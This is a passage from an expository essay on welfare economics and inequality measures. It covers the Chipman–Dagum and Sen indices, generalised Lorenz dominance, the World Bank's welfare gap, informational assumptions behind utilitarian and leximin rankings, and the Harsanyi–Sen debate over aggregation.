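The Sen index is the borderline case. In an infinitely large population the two changes would cancel, and in any finite one the index rises a little. A function that gives equality a larger exponent than the mean, such as mean × (1 − Gini)², fails in a large population. Amiel and Cowell point out an index in the published literature that fails too. The economists John Chipman and Camilo Dagum had used

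mean × (1 − Gini)/(1 + Gini),

in which the Gini coefficient lowers the result twice, once in the numerator and once in the denominator. In Amiel and Cowell's example, three people have incomes of 4,500, 4,000 and 3,500, and the first income rises to 4,600.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mean income | 4,000 | 4,033 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.056 | 0.061 |
| Mean × (1 − Gini) | 3,778 | 3,789 |
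| Mean/(1 + Gini) | 3,789 | 3,803 |
| Chipman–Dagum index | 3,579 | 3,572 |

The mean rises by 0.8 per cent, but the factor (1 − Gini)/(1 + Gini) falls by 1 per cent, so the Chipman–Dagum index falls. This can also happen in a large society. If the Gini coefficient is 0.4, a gain to anyone in the richest 9 per cent lowers the index. An analyst who used it to judge economic growth could therefore report a loss of welfare in a year when no one's income fell.

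The average and a measure of spread can be an inadequate summary of a distribution even when the function combining them respects gains. The distributions (2, 5, 11) and (3, 3, 12) both have a mean of 6 and a Gini coefficient of one third, so every function of those two numbers ranks them equally. However, the sum of square roots ranks the first distribution higher, while the sum of −1/u ranks the second higher.

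### When all inequality-averse functions agree

Atkinson's Lorenz-curve test shows when the choice of function does not matter. It originally covered only additive functions with a concave curve, which left out the Gini-based function and other non-additive ones. Dasgupta, Sen and Starrett (1973) removed this restriction in *Notes on the measurement of inequality*. Since Pigou–Dalton transfers lead from the lower curve to the higher one, any function that rises with every such transfer must give the higher curve a higher value, whether or not the function is additive. Functions that never fall with such transfers are called S-concave.

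The profiles (1, 4, 10) and (2, 5, 8) both total 15, and moving 1 unit from the richest person to each of the others turns the first into the second. This raises the sum of square roots from 6.16 to 6.48, the Gini-based function from 3 to 3.67, and maximin from 1 to 2. All three rank the second profile higher, while the plain sum ranks the two equally.

Policies usually change the total as well. The economist Anthony Shorrocks dealt with this in 1983 by replacing shares with amounts. His generalised Lorenz curve shows what the worst-off person has, what the two worst-off have together, and so on up to the total. *Inequality and Welfare in Market Economies* (Foster, Majumdar and Mitra, 1990) defines one distribution as dominating another if these cumulative amounts are at least as high everywhere and higher somewhere. No S-concave function that respects gains can then rank the dominated distribution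 higher.

| Profile | Worst-off person | Both people |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 9) | 1 | 10 |
| (3, 8) | 3 | 11 |
| (4, 4) | 4 | 8 |

The curve for (3, 8) lies above the curve for (1, 9). The Pareto principle does not rank these profiles, because moving from (1, 9) to (3, 8) gives Ana 2 more and Ben 1 less. The utilitarian sum, the Gini-based function, the power family and maximin all rank (3, 8) higher. The curves for (1, 9) and (4, 4) cross because (1, 9) has less at the bottom but more in total, so the sum and maximin rank them in opposite orders.

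Lorenz curves also cross in real data. Sen compared two surveys of rural consumption in India, both for 1964–65. The National Council of Applied Economic Research found that the poorest tenth had 3.77 per cent of the total, against 3.48 per cent in the National Sample Survey, so the Council's distribution is more equal by that measure. But it is less equal by the Gini coefficient, which is 0.32 for the Council's survey and 0.29 for the other.

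Bellù and Liberati, in *Social Welfare Analysis of Income Distributions*, note that Shorrocks's theorem cannot rank distributions whose generalised Lorenz curves cross, and that ranking them takes further restrictions on the welfare function. A common one is that a given transfer does more good lower down the income scale. If two distributions have the same mean and their curves cross once, all additive functions with this property rank the one whose curve starts higher as better, provided its variance is no larger. For example, the curve for (3, 4, 11) starts above the curve for (1, 7, 10) and then falls below it, but (3, 4, 11) has the lower variance, so all these functions rank it as better. The variance can therefore help rank distributions whose curves cross, even though subtracting it from the mean is a poor way to measure welfare.

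A better Lorenz curve for incomes does not guarantee a better distribution of utilities, because transfers can change prices. Foster and colleagues give an example with three people who have the same utility function. Two are poor and spend everything on one good, while the third is rich and divides extra spending between two goods. The rich person gives a tiny amount to the first poor person and a much larger amount to the second. Both poor people's income shares rise, so the Lorenz curve improves. The two goods initially have the same price, but the second poor person's extra spending raises the price of the good both poor people buy to 7/6 of the other's. The first poor person can then buy about 11.6 units instead of 12. The utilities change from (600, 600, 610) to (593, 601, 608), and no welfare function that respects gains and is S-concave ranks the second profile above the first.

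Foster and colleagues show that the comparison is reliable if we value both sets of purchases at the prices of one of them, and the distribution bought at those prices has the higher generalised Lorenz curve. In their example, the curves cross whichever prices we use, so the test is inconclusive, which is better than the wrong result we get from income shares.

### The welfare gap

Distribution-sensitive measures remain rare outside specialist work. Kraay, Lakner and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Distribution Sensitive Welfare Measures*, found 61,493 documents in a database of economic research that mentioned average income, 744 that mentioned the Atkinson index and 258 that mentioned the Sen index. Kraay and colleagues, most of whom work at the World Bank, blame formulas and units that non-specialists find hard to understand. They propose the welfare gap, the average factor by which people's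 incomes must be multiplied to reach a reference level:

welfare gap = average of z/y,

where y is a person's income and z is the reference level, $25 a day in their calculations. A lower number is better. The World Bank adopted the measure under the name "Prosperity Gap" and has since raised the standard to $28 a day, in 2021 prices adjusted for the cost of living in each country. The World Bank's *Shared prosperity constitutes both income growth and inequality reduction* gives the example of one person on $14 a day, who needs to double their income, and another on $7, who needs four times as much. The welfare gap for the two of them is 3.

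The average includes people above the standard, whose factors are below 1. Against a standard of $25, incomes of $20 and $33.33 give factors of 1.25 and 0.75. These average 1, though one of the two people is still short of $25. Our World in Data's *Prosperity gap* page is therefore a little too simple in describing the measure as the factor needed to bring everyone to the standard.

The welfare gap ranks distributions exactly as Atkinson's function of incomes does at ε = 2. At that value, the equally distributed equivalent is the harmonic mean, and the welfare gap is z divided by it. With z at $28 and incomes of $14 and $7, the harmonic mean is $9.33 and the gap is 3. The World Bank explains that the person with half the income gets double the importance. That is right for equal percentage gains, but an extra dollar reduces the gap four times as much if it goes to the person on $7 rather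 than the person on $14.

Like the Sen index, the welfare gap splits into a mean and a measure of inequality:

welfare gap = (z/mean income) × average of (mean income/y).

The first factor measures how far average income falls short of the standard. The second is 1 when everyone has the same income and grows as incomes spread out. For incomes of $14 and $7, the factors are 2.67 and 1.125. The measure still satisfies the Pareto principle, because a rise in one person's income lowers that person's term in the average and leaves the others unchanged. If a rise in Ben's income increases the inequality factor, the first factor falls by proportionally more.

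Kraay and colleagues calculate that the global welfare gap fell from 11.1 in 1990 to 5.0 in 2019, an average of 2.7 per cent a year. Growth in the world's mean income, from $11.60 to $18 a day, contributed 1.5 percentage points of this, and falling inequality between countries, mostly from growth in China and India, contributed 1.4. Rising inequality within countries offset 0.2 points. A measure of average income alone would have missed nearly half of the improvement. In Sub-Saharan Africa the gap was still 11.7 in 2019, higher than the world figure for 1990. The World Bank's own series, which uses the $28 standard, falls from close to 13 in 1981 to 4.5 in 2026.

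The measure also changes comparisons between rich countries. In 2019 mean income was $83.60 a day in the United States and $58.90 in France. But the welfare gap was 1.22 in the United States and 0.58 in France, because the American inequality factor was three times the French one. If its income distribution stayed the same, the United States would need more than twice its mean income to match France's welfare gap.

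The comparison between the United States and France calls for caution because 1/y becomes enormous as income approaches zero, so a few very low incomes can dominate the result. Kraay and colleagues replace every income below $0.25 a day with $0.25, which still gives each such person a factor of 100. About two-thirds of one per cent of Americans recorded at that floor would be enough to produce the whole difference from France. Our World in Data explains that surveys in high-income countries usually measure income after taxes and benefits, and that a retired person living comfortably on savings can have an income of zero. Kraay and colleagues report that the levels and trends of the welfare gap hold up for a plausible range of floors. This is more reassuring about the global trend, which reflects the incomes of billions of poor people, than about a comparison of two rich countries where nearly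 everyone is above the standard.

### The price of a simple measure

Kraay and colleagues arrived at ε = 2 indirectly, starting from two properties that make a measure easy to use. The first is that the figure for a whole population should be the average of the figures for its subgroups, weighted by their size. The second is that the measure should be in units of income, so that converting dollars into pesos converts the measure in the same proportion, and when everyone has the same income and it rises by $5, the measure changes by $5. They prove that no inequality-averse measure has both properties.

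1. We can divide a population into ever smaller subgroups until each contains one person. The measure must therefore be an average of terms f(y), one for each person.
2. If everyone has income a, this average is just f(a). Raising everyone's income to b has to change it by b − a, so f is a straight line with a slope of 1 (or of −1, for a measure that falls as welfare rises).
3. The average of a straight line is mean income plus or minus a constant. A transfer from a rich person to a poor one does not change it.

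They avoid the theorem by allowing the measure to be a ratio of two incomes instead of an amount of money. With one reference income z, a population in which everyone has income a must then score either a/z or z/a. In the first case, the measure is mean income divided by z, which ignores distribution. In the second, it is the welfare gap, the average of z/y, where y is each person's income. Among measures with a single reference income, the welfare gap is the only inequality-averse one that meets the relaxed requirements.

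The degree of inequality aversion therefore comes from the demand for simplicity, not from a view about justice. Kraay and colleagues acknowledge that simplicity can restrict the ethics of a measure, and they defend 2 as a plausible value on separate grounds. The theorem is no reason for someone who thinks ε should be 1 or 3 to change their mind. They can keep income units and use Atkinson's equally distributed equivalent, which exists for every ε, but they have to give up simple averaging across groups. If one group has two people on $7 each and another has two on $14 each, the groups' equivalents at ε = 2 are $7 and $14, which average $10.50, but the equivalent for all four people is $9.33.

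## What must be known about people's welfare before these functions can be used?

The welfare gap divides one income by another, which makes sense because everyone's income is measured in the same unit and from the same zero. Utility has no agreed unit or zero, so applying these functions to utilities requires assuming that people's welfare can be compared in particular ways, and the assumption differs from one function to the next.

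Before Sen's (1970) *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, economists had mostly considered two extremes, in which welfare was either fully comparable between people or not comparable at all. The cases in between turned out to be very important. In *On Weights and Measures*, Sen (1977) describes the conditions that economists impose on welfare judgements as constraints on information, because each condition excludes some kind of fact from the judgement.

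### Same facts, different numbers

The ratio between two temperature readings depends on the scale. For example, 20°C is double the reading of 10°C, but in Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 68 and 50. To test a welfare function for a similar dependence on scale, economists decide which comparisons of welfare are meaningful, list the changes to the welfare numbers that leave those comparisons intact, and require the function's ranking of outcomes to stay the same under all such changes.

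Suppose we can compare the sizes of one person's gains and losses, but cannot compare welfare between people. We may then choose a new zero and a new unit for Ana without changing Ben's scale. Moving from (1, 9) to (4, 4) raises Ana's welfare from 1 to 4 and lowers Ben's from 9 to 4. If we rescale both, the same move can take Ana from 1 to 400 and Ben from 9 to 8.99. Other scales can make Ana's gain tiny and Ben's loss enormous. A ranking that stays the same on all these scales has to settle every conflict between them in favour of the same person.

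That is the two-person case of a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. Arrow assumed that the rule can handle any set of preferences, and that it ranks two outcomes using only people's preferences between those two. If the rule also counts any change that everyone prefers as an improvement, one person's preference must always decide. Arrow used only each person's order of preference, but Sen showed in 1970 that the result still holds when the rule can also compare the sizes of each person's own gains. A von Neumann–Morgenstern scale, which represents one person's choices among lotteries, has an arbitrary zero and unit, so it does not by itself allow comparisons between people.

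### Comparing gains but not levels

If everyone's utility has the same unit but each person's zero is still arbitrary, we can say that Ana gains more than Ben loses, but not that she is worse off than he is. In a 1977 article, d'Aspremont and Gevers proved that the utilitarian sum is then the only rule that counts a gain for everyone as an improvement and is impartial between people, a condition economists call anonymity. They credit the short proof to the mathematician John Milnor. It goes as follows for Ana and Ben.

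1. Compare (1, 9) with (5, 5). Lower Ana's scale by 1, which gives (0, 9) and (4, 5).
2. Lower Ben's scale by 5, which gives (0, 4) and (4, 0).
3. These differ only in who has which utility, so impartiality makes them equally good. The original profiles must be equally good too.
4. Since (5, 5) is better than (4, 4) for both people, (1, 9) is also better than (4, 4).

The proof doesn't assume that utilities should be added, but its third step uses impartiality to swap Ana's 0 with Ben's 0. That swap seems fair only if the two zeros describe equally good lives, and we chose both zeros for convenience. Someone who thinks Ana is worse off than Ben would reject the first two steps, because they remove that difference.

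### Comparing levels but not gains

Suppose instead that we can rank welfare levels across people and outcomes but can't tell how far apart they are. We can then replace the welfare numbers with any others, as long as we make the same replacements for everyone and keep the order. Moving from (1, 9) to (2, 8) raises Ana's welfare from 1 to 2 and lowers Ben's from 9 to 8. If we replace 1, 2, 8 and 9 with 1, 1.1, 1.2 and 1000, this becomes a move from (1, 1000) to (1.1, 1.2). A rule that approves one move must therefore approve the other, although in the second Ben loses nearly everything for a tiny gain to Ana.

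d'Aspremont (1985), in *Axioms for Social Welfare Orderings*, shows what follows if the ranking also satisfies the Pareto principle, impartiality and separability. Either the worse-off person wins every conflict of this kind or the better-off person does. The first possibility is leximin. The second is its mirror image, leximax, which ranks outcomes by the best-off person and breaks ties by the second best-off. To exclude leximax we need only "minimal equity", the requirement that the worse-off person prevail in at least one such conflict. Without separability, there are other possibilities. Some fixed position in the order must still decide, but it could be the middle one, so that a society is as well off as its median member.

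The economist Peter Hammond derived leximin in 1976 without any assumption about what is comparable. His equity axiom applies the principle behind Sen's chain of small steps whenever two outcomes differ only for two people. If one of them is worse off than the other in both outcomes, the outcome that is better for that person must be at least as good as the other outcome. The axiom extends Sen's Weak Equity Axiom from dividing income to any choice between outcomes. Leximin is the only ranking that satisfies the axiom, the Pareto principle and impartiality.

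Comparing (2, 3) with (1, 100) shows why. The profile (1.5, 1.8) is worse than (2, 3) for both people. Hammond's axiom makes (1.5, 1.8) at least as good as (1, 100), because Ana is the worse-off person in both and prefers (1.5, 1.8). So (2, 3) is better than (1, 100). The same argument works whenever the worst-off person has more in one profile than in the other.

The axiom puts no limit on how much the better-off person may lose. Sen thought in 1976 that this objection is meaningful only if we can compare gains and losses.

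### One axiom apart

The sum and leximin share most of their axioms, although they look like opposite views of justice. Gonzalez and Pnevmatikos (2023) recount in *A Story of Consistency* that d'Aspremont and Gevers, in a 1977 article, derived both from the Pareto principle, impartiality and the requirement to rank two outcomes using only people's utilities in those two, adding one further axiom for each. The added axiom is an equity axiom like Hammond's for leximin, and for the sum it is that resetting each person's zero independently does not change the ranking.

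An assumption about information alone can also separate the sum from leximin. Both satisfy the Pareto principle, impartiality, separability and minimal equity. If we add that only welfare gains can be compared between people, we get the sum, and if we add that only welfare levels can be compared, we get leximin. d'Aspremont calls this a "disturbing conclusion".

The dispute between Bentham's followers and Rawls's is about more than measurement. A ranking of outcomes may leave out a fact about people's welfare because we cannot find it out or because we think it should not count, and the theorems treat both cases the same way. A utilitarian who knows that Ana is worse off than Ben, but still ranks outcomes as if the zero point on each person's welfare scale were arbitrary, is taking a moral position that the theorem does not support.

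### Comparing both levels and gains

Even when we can compare both levels and gains in welfare, there is very little room for compromise between the sum and leximin. Economists call this case cardinal full comparability. Everyone shares one scale with an arbitrary zero and unit, like a thermometer. Deschamps and Gevers showed in 1978 that, with three or more people, a ranking that satisfies the Pareto principle, impartiality, separability and minimal equity is either leximin or a rule that agrees with the sum whenever two totals differ. In the same year, the economist Eric Maskin replaced minimal equity with continuity, the requirement that small enough changes in utility never reverse a strict ranking. Leximin fails this requirement, which leaves only the sum.

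If welfare has only thermometer-like scales, anyone who rejects both the sum and leximin must give up full separability. Without it, we can mix the average with the utility of the worst-off person in any fixed proportion, as Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, knew from his earlier theorem. We can also weight people by rank. If separability has to hold only while everybody keeps the same place in the order, then continuity, the Pareto principle, impartiality and the Pigou–Dalton condition for utility leave exactly the family of rank-weighted functions that includes the Gini-based one.

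Roberts points out that even then, no rule can become more sensitive to inequality as inequality grows. Suppose a rule counts (8, 14) as exactly as good as (10, 10). Halving all the distances from 10 gives (9, 12), and doubling them gives (6, 18). These are changes of scale, so the rule must count both as equal to (10, 10) too. A power function with α of about 2.5 also counts (8, 14) as equal to (10, 10), but it counts (9, 12) as good as 10.2 for each person and (6, 18) as good as only 8.5 for each. A rule of this kind also cannot distinguish a society in which everyone is desperately poor from one in which everyone is rich, because adding the same amount to everyone's utility leaves the gaps between people and everyone's position unchanged.

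### Two reversals

The curved additive functions do make these distinctions, so they must use more information. The table compares (1, 9) with (4, 4) when we add 10 to every utility and when we divide every utility by 10. Each entry is the equally distributed equivalent of the unequal profile. The unequal profile is better than the equal one if its entry is higher than the number in the column heading.

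| Function | (1, 9) against 4 each | (11, 19) against 14 each | (0.1, 0.9) against 0.4 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 5 | 15 | 0.5 |
| Logarithm (α = 1) | 3 | 14.5 | 0.3 |
| Exponential (κ = 0.5) | 2.4 | 12.4 | 0.46 |
| Gini-based | 3 | 13 | 0.3 |
| Maximin | 1 | 11 | 0.1 |

The sum ranks the unequal profile higher in every column, while the Gini-based function and maximin rank the equal one higher. The logarithmic function switches to the unequal profile when we add 10, because 11 and 19 are much closer in proportion than 1 and 9. The exponential function switches when we divide by 10, because it depends on the absolute gap, which shrinks from 8 to 0.8.

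Roberts in 1980 and the economists Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson in 1982 proved exactly which rankings are possible, depending on how utility is measured. Their results assume at least three people with positive utilities, and a ranking that satisfies the Pareto principle, impartiality, continuity, separability and the Pigou–Dalton condition for utility. If the zero of the utility scale is meaningful and only the unit is arbitrary, the ranking must come from the power family, which includes the logarithm and the sum. If the unit is meaningful and only the zero is arbitrary, the ranking must come from the exponential family or be the sum.

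A meaningful zero might be a poverty line, or the point at which a life is neither good nor bad for the person living it. On the second reading, some people's utilities may be negative, which creates a difficulty. Blackorby and Donaldson's theorem for utilities of either sign, which d'Aspremont reports, allows only power functions that are continuous through zero, which rules out the logarithm and any α of 1 or more. The square-root rule is still allowed, but it must give a utility of −9 a score of −3, or some fixed multiple of that. It then ranks (−1, −9), which scores −4, above (−5, −5), which scores about −4.5. So a rule that favours equality among people with good lives favours inequality among people with terrible ones. The only way to avoid this within the theorem is to add the utilities without transforming them, perhaps with a larger fixed weight on those below zero.

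A meaningful unit is harder to find. In 1952 Leo Goodman and Harry Markowitz suggested counting the smallest differences a person can notice. Luce and Raiffa objected in 1957 with an example of two voters. One ranks a hundred candidates and puts 99 steps between the two who are actually standing. The other cares about a single issue, sorts all the candidates into those for and those against, and sees only one step between the two. Counting steps gives the first voter 99 times as much influence, although the second may care far more. Yew-Kwang Ng argued in 1975 that people's thresholds for various feelings are nearly the same. That would make the method less erratic, but noticing finer differences would still not mean caring more about them.

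### When a change of numbers is a real change

The reversals are a problem only if adding 10 to the welfare numbers or dividing them by 10 leaves people's actual welfare unchanged. If Ana and Ben both become much better off, moving from (1, 9) to (11, 19), someone may reasonably mind the gap of 8 less than before. Sen noticed in 1977 that the usual framework does not distinguish such a gain from a change of scale, because a welfare function takes only the numbers as input.

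Morreau and Weymark (2016), in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*, illustrate the problem with a choice between two options that give two people welfare levels of (40, 70) or (50, 50). Suppose a society prefers the higher total, but gives priority to the worst-off person when anyone falls below some threshold. It chooses (40, 70). Then everyone's welfare halves, the options become (20, 35) and (25, 25), and the society switches to the equal one. If it then halves the unit of measurement, the numbers return to their original values, and a function of the numbers alone has to switch back to the unequal option, though nobody's life has improved. They propose that the social choice should depend on the scale as well as the numbers.

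On their proposal, the exponential function gives the same ranking after a change of unit, provided we adjust κ. If we divide every utility by 10, we multiply κ by 10, from 0.5 to 5, and (0.4, 0.4) still ranks above (0.1, 0.9). If we add 10 to every utility, we subtract 10 again before taking the logarithm. The zero and the unit can be conventions, like the metre, but we have to say which life counts as zero, or which gain counts as one unit, because the answer affects the ranking. If a person with a utility of 1 is 1 above the zero that matters, α = 1 favours (4, 4) over (1, 9). If that person is 11 above it, α = 1 favours (1, 9), so α does not specify a degree of inequality aversion unless the zero is also stated.

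Many utilitarians already need such a zero. Roberts notes that judging whether it is good for more people to exist requires comparing their welfare with some norm. Two people at 4 have a lower total than one person at 9, but adding 10 to each utility makes their total higher. Utilitarians who use the total to compare populations of different sizes therefore cannot object that the power family requires too much information.

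### What this means for Sen's objection

If we can compare people's gains in utility but not their levels, it is meaningless to say that Ana is worse off than Ben in the disability example, because moving the zero on her scale can put her ahead. We can't apply the Weak Equity Axiom, which applies when one person is worse off than another at every level of income, and we can't state the Pigou–Dalton condition for utility. Inequality of utility is undefined, so one can't be averse or even indifferent to it.

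A utilitarian who believes that people's gains in welfare can be compared but their levels cannot can therefore reject Sen's objection as meaningless. But few people seem to believe this when they think about actual lives, such as the prisoner's and the guard's. Sen expected much more agreement about the order of people's welfare than about any numerical scale for it. Utilitarians also compare levels when they defend the sum with examples in which some people have a well-being of 80 and others 20.

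We can make some judgements about inequality by comparing only people's levels of welfare. Sen (1976) counts one outcome as more unequal than another if the better-off person is higher in it and the worse-off person is lower. So (1, 9) is more unequal than (2, 8) under any relabelling that preserves the order of the numbers. If richer people are always better off, a distribution of a fixed total income with a higher Lorenz curve has less inequality of welfare in this sense, and the proof does not assume that marginal utility diminishes. But with levels alone, the Gini coefficient of utilities is undefined, because it depends on the size of the gaps. We also couldn't say whether a reduction in inequality justified the loss to the better-off.

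To weigh Ana's position against Ben's loss, as Sen wanted, we need to compare both levels and gains of utility between people. These comparisons need not be exact, as in Sen's example of Nero. Suppose we know only that one of Ana's units is worth between half and twice one of Ben's. A change that gives Ana 3 units and takes 1 from Ben raises total utility anywhere in that range, since her gain is worth at least 1.5 of his units. Moving from (1, 9) to (4, 4) gives Ana 3 and takes 5 from Ben, so whether the total rises or falls depends on the true ratio. Utilitarians can be sure that (1, 9) is better only if they are sure that Ana's unit is worth less than five-thirds of Ben's.

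## Does Harsanyi's theorem show that only the sum is rational?

Other arguments for the utilitarian sum start from limits on what we can compare between people, but John Harsanyi's starts from risk. He argued that anyone who chooses rationally among risky policies, and never overrides what everybody prefers, must rank outcomes by adding up utilities. If he was right, anyone who cares how utility is distributed is either making an error of reasoning or willing to ignore unanimous preferences. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, credit him with the first compelling arguments for adding up utilities, a step that Mill, Sidgwick and Hare had taken for granted.

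### Numbers from lotteries

A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that if someone's preferences among lotteries satisfy certain axioms, we can give every outcome a number so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected number. The axioms require that:

- The person can rank all lotteries without going round in circles.
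- If A is better than B and B is better than C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B (continuity).
- If A is better than B, then a 30 per cent chance of A, with C otherwise, is better than a 30 per cent chance of B, with C otherwise. The same goes for any other C and any other probability above zero (independence).

To find the numbers for Ana, we can give her worst outcome 0 and her best outcome 10. If she is indifferent between living by the sea and a lottery with a 70 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 30 per cent chance of the worst, living by the sea gets 7. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, but once we have chosen them, her preferences among gambles determine all the other numbers. Sen calls such numbers V-values to distinguish them from welfare, and he and Harsanyi disagree about whether the two are the same.

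### The aggregation theorem

Harsanyi published his aggregation theorem in 1955. It concerns a social observer, who can be any person or institution that ranks outcomes for society, and it has three assumptions:

- Each individual's preferences among lotteries over social outcomes satisfy the axioms.
- The observer's preferences satisfy them too.
- The Pareto principle holds for lotteries. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the observer, and if someone prefers one of them and nobody prefers the other, the observer prefers it.

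Then the observer's V-value for any lottery is a weighted sum of individual V-values,

W = a₁V₁ + a₂V₂ + … + aₙVₙ + b,

where the weights a₁ to aₙ can all be positive. For Ana and Ben, the proof goes roughly as follows.

1. Take two lotteries that have the same expected V-value for Ana and the same expected V-value for Ben. Both people are indifferent, so the observer is too. W therefore depends only on Ana's and Ben's expected V-values.
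2. Now toss a coin to choose between any two lotteries. Ana's V-value for the toss is the average of her V-values for the two lotteries, and the same is true of Ben and of the observer. So when Ana's and Ben's numbers move halfway from one lottery to the other, W does too. Unequal odds work in the same way.
3. A function with this property has no curvature, so it must be a weighted sum of the two numbers plus a constant.
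4. If Ana's number can rise while Ben's stays the same, the Pareto principle makes her weight positive. The same argument applies to Ben.

Summing a curved function of V-values violates one of the theorem's assumptions, the Pareto principle. Suppose the observer adds the square roots of V-values and ranks lotteries by the expected total. Ben has 4 whatever happens, and Ana gets either 5 for certain or an even chance of 1 and 9. Both are indifferent, since Ana's gamble averages 5 and Ben's value doesn't change. But the observer gives the certain option √5 + √4 ≈ 4.24 and the gamble (√1 + √9)/2 + √4 = 4. The observer is more cautious about Ana's life than she is, and so prefers the certain option even though Ana and Ben are both indifferent.

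*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that if the observer violates this principle only slightly, W stays close to a weighted sum.

### Weights and probabilities

The theorem gives a weighted sum, but utilitarians want equal weights. If we multiply Ana's V-values by ten, her weight falls to a tenth, so we can make all the weights equal just by choosing everyone's units. That would not show that a gain of one unit is as large for Ana as for Ben. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) makes the same point about a version of the theorem for infinite populations, which cannot guarantee equal weights unless the scale of each person's utility is meaningful. If Ana and Ben have identical preferences among lotteries, the theorem does not even fix the weights for a given choice of units. When their V-values are identical, V₁ + V₂ and 3V₁ − V₂ are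 equal for every lottery.

Harsanyi acknowledged in 1955 that the weights might be unequal, and proposed setting them by comparing utilities between people. In *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, Mongin (1994) proved a version of the theorem that covers many possible sets of utility functions instead of one, which allows the weights to stay the same from one set to another.

The theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Suppose Ana and Ben each have 20, and a project will give them (29, 9) if it succeeds and (9, 29) if it fails. Ana thinks the probability of success is 90 per cent, and Ben thinks it is 10 per cent. Each expects 27 from the project, so both want it, even though it is certain to lower their total from 40 to 38. Mongin and Pivato argue in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* that Harsanyi's assumptions generally contradict one another when people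 differ in both their probabilities and their utilities. They think this challenges any use of the theorem, because economists usually treat probabilities as personal beliefs. The debate between Harsanyi and Sen mostly concerns cases in which everyone agrees on the probabilities.

### The impartial observer

Harsanyi had sketched another argument for the sum in 1953, in which an impartial observer judges a society by imagining an equal chance of being each of its members, with that person's circumstances and preferences. The profile (1, 9) then becomes a lottery with an even chance of 1 or 9. If the observer's preferences among such lotteries satisfy the axioms, and the observer ranks Ana's possible lives as Ana does, the observer ranks societies by their members' average V-value, so (1, 9) ties with (5, 5). Rawls's parties choose principles of justice in similar ignorance, but he refused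 to give them equal probabilities or expected utilities and concluded that they would look to the worst-off position. Mongin and Pivato describe a further difficulty, which the economist Prasanta Pattanaik noticed in 1968. The observer's own attitude to risk affects the ranking, so two impartial observers can disagree. Mongin and Pivato also report a 2010 result for observers who may treat a gamble over who they will be differently from a gamble over what will happen. Such observers add up a curved function of each person's V-value, so the plain sum no longer follows.

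### Harsanyi's case against Sen

In a 1975 article, Harsanyi used the aggregation theorem against Sen. He attributed to Sen a theory in which social welfare depends on the mean of people's utilities and some measure of their dispersion, and he thought it copied a familiar idea about gambling with money. Suppose Ana's V-value is the square root of her income, and she has a ticket with an even chance of paying 1 or 81. The average prize is 41, but she would exchange the ticket for 25, so its value to her depends on the spread of the prizes as well as their mean. In V-values, the prizes are worth 1 and 9, and the ticket is worth their average, 5. Subtracting more for the gap between 1 and 9 would count her dislike of risk twice. Harsanyi accused Sen of making the same mistake with a society's distribution of utility, and called it "an illegitimate transfer" from amounts of money to levels of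 utility.

Harsanyi considered the axioms of choice under risk to be requirements of rationality, and thought that people acting on behalf of others must meet standards at least as high as in their private affairs. He therefore argued that anyone who finds the sum insufficiently egalitarian should reject what he called the individualism axiom, the part of the Pareto principle that makes society indifferent whenever everyone in it is. In the example with Ana's gamble, rejecting this axiom means admitting that the observer prefers the certain option although it is no better for anybody. Harsanyi thought this would often put equality ahead of humanitarian concern.

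### Sen's reply

Sen replied in 1976 that the theory of average and dispersion, in the form Harsanyi gave it, was "a figment of Harsanyi's imagination". Harsanyi had cited a single page of *On Economic Inequality*, and Sen found nothing there to justify the attribution. Sen's other writings mostly support his denial. He had already criticised the use of the variance, and his own measure, mean income multiplied by one minus the Gini coefficient, applies to incomes, for which Harsanyi agreed that dispersion can matter. Sen added that it would be "grotesque" to apply a non-linear function to V-values.

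His main reply was that he had never been talking about V-values. They are useful for predicting choices under risk, but people who say that social welfare is a non-linear function of individual welfare can mean how well off people are. He illustrated this with an imaginary conversation about two states, x and y. With Ana and Ben as the two people, the speaker who represents Sen's view gives these numbers:

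| | Ana in y | Ana in x | Ben in x | Ben in y | Total in y | Total in x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare | 0 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| V-values | 0 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 10 | 11 |

On weekdays the speaker compares only levels of welfare, and recommends x because it is more equal. On Saturdays the speaker can also judge the size of the gaps, using the welfare numbers in the first row. Total welfare is higher in y, but the speaker still recommends x, and does not follow the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. On Sundays the speaker follows the axioms. The welfare numbers stay the same, but the speaker's preferences among lotteries over being Ana or Ben now produce the V-values in the second row. For example, being Ben in x is as good as a 70 per cent chance of being Ben in y and a 30 per cent chance of being Ana in y. The V-values have a higher total in x, as the theorem requires of someone who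 recommends x.

So the Sunday speaker satisfies Harsanyi's axioms and is also averse to inequality of welfare. The V-values rise with welfare at a diminishing rate. Going from 0 to 2 adds 4, from 2 to 5 adds 3, and from 5 to 10 adds another 3. They are close to a square-root curve scaled to reach 10, which would give 4.5 instead of 4 at welfare 2, and 7.1 instead of 7 at welfare 5. Adding V-values is therefore nearly the same as adding the square roots of welfare, which a prioritarian might do.

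The other speaker objects that the welfare numbers have no connection with observed behaviour. Sen's speaker answers that the V-values have none either, since nobody chooses between being Ana and being Ben, and that both sets of numbers come from introspection. This is a good answer to the impartial observer argument, but it is weaker against the aggregation theorem, in which each person's V-values come from gambles over that person's own life, which people do face. The observer there cannot adjust Ana's V-values to express a view about distribution, except by changing her weight as a whole.

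Harsanyi rejected the distinction. In a 1977 rejoinder, quoted in Greaves's *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, he accused Sen of acting like a utilitarian while choosing words that disguise it, a "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". But if the welfare numbers mean anything, the disagreement is about more than words, because the Sunday speaker recommends x and someone who added up the numbers would recommend y. In his 1977 reply, *Non-Linear Social Welfare Functions*, Sen answered that the theorem "does not yield utilitarianism as such", only linearity.

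### What V-values measure

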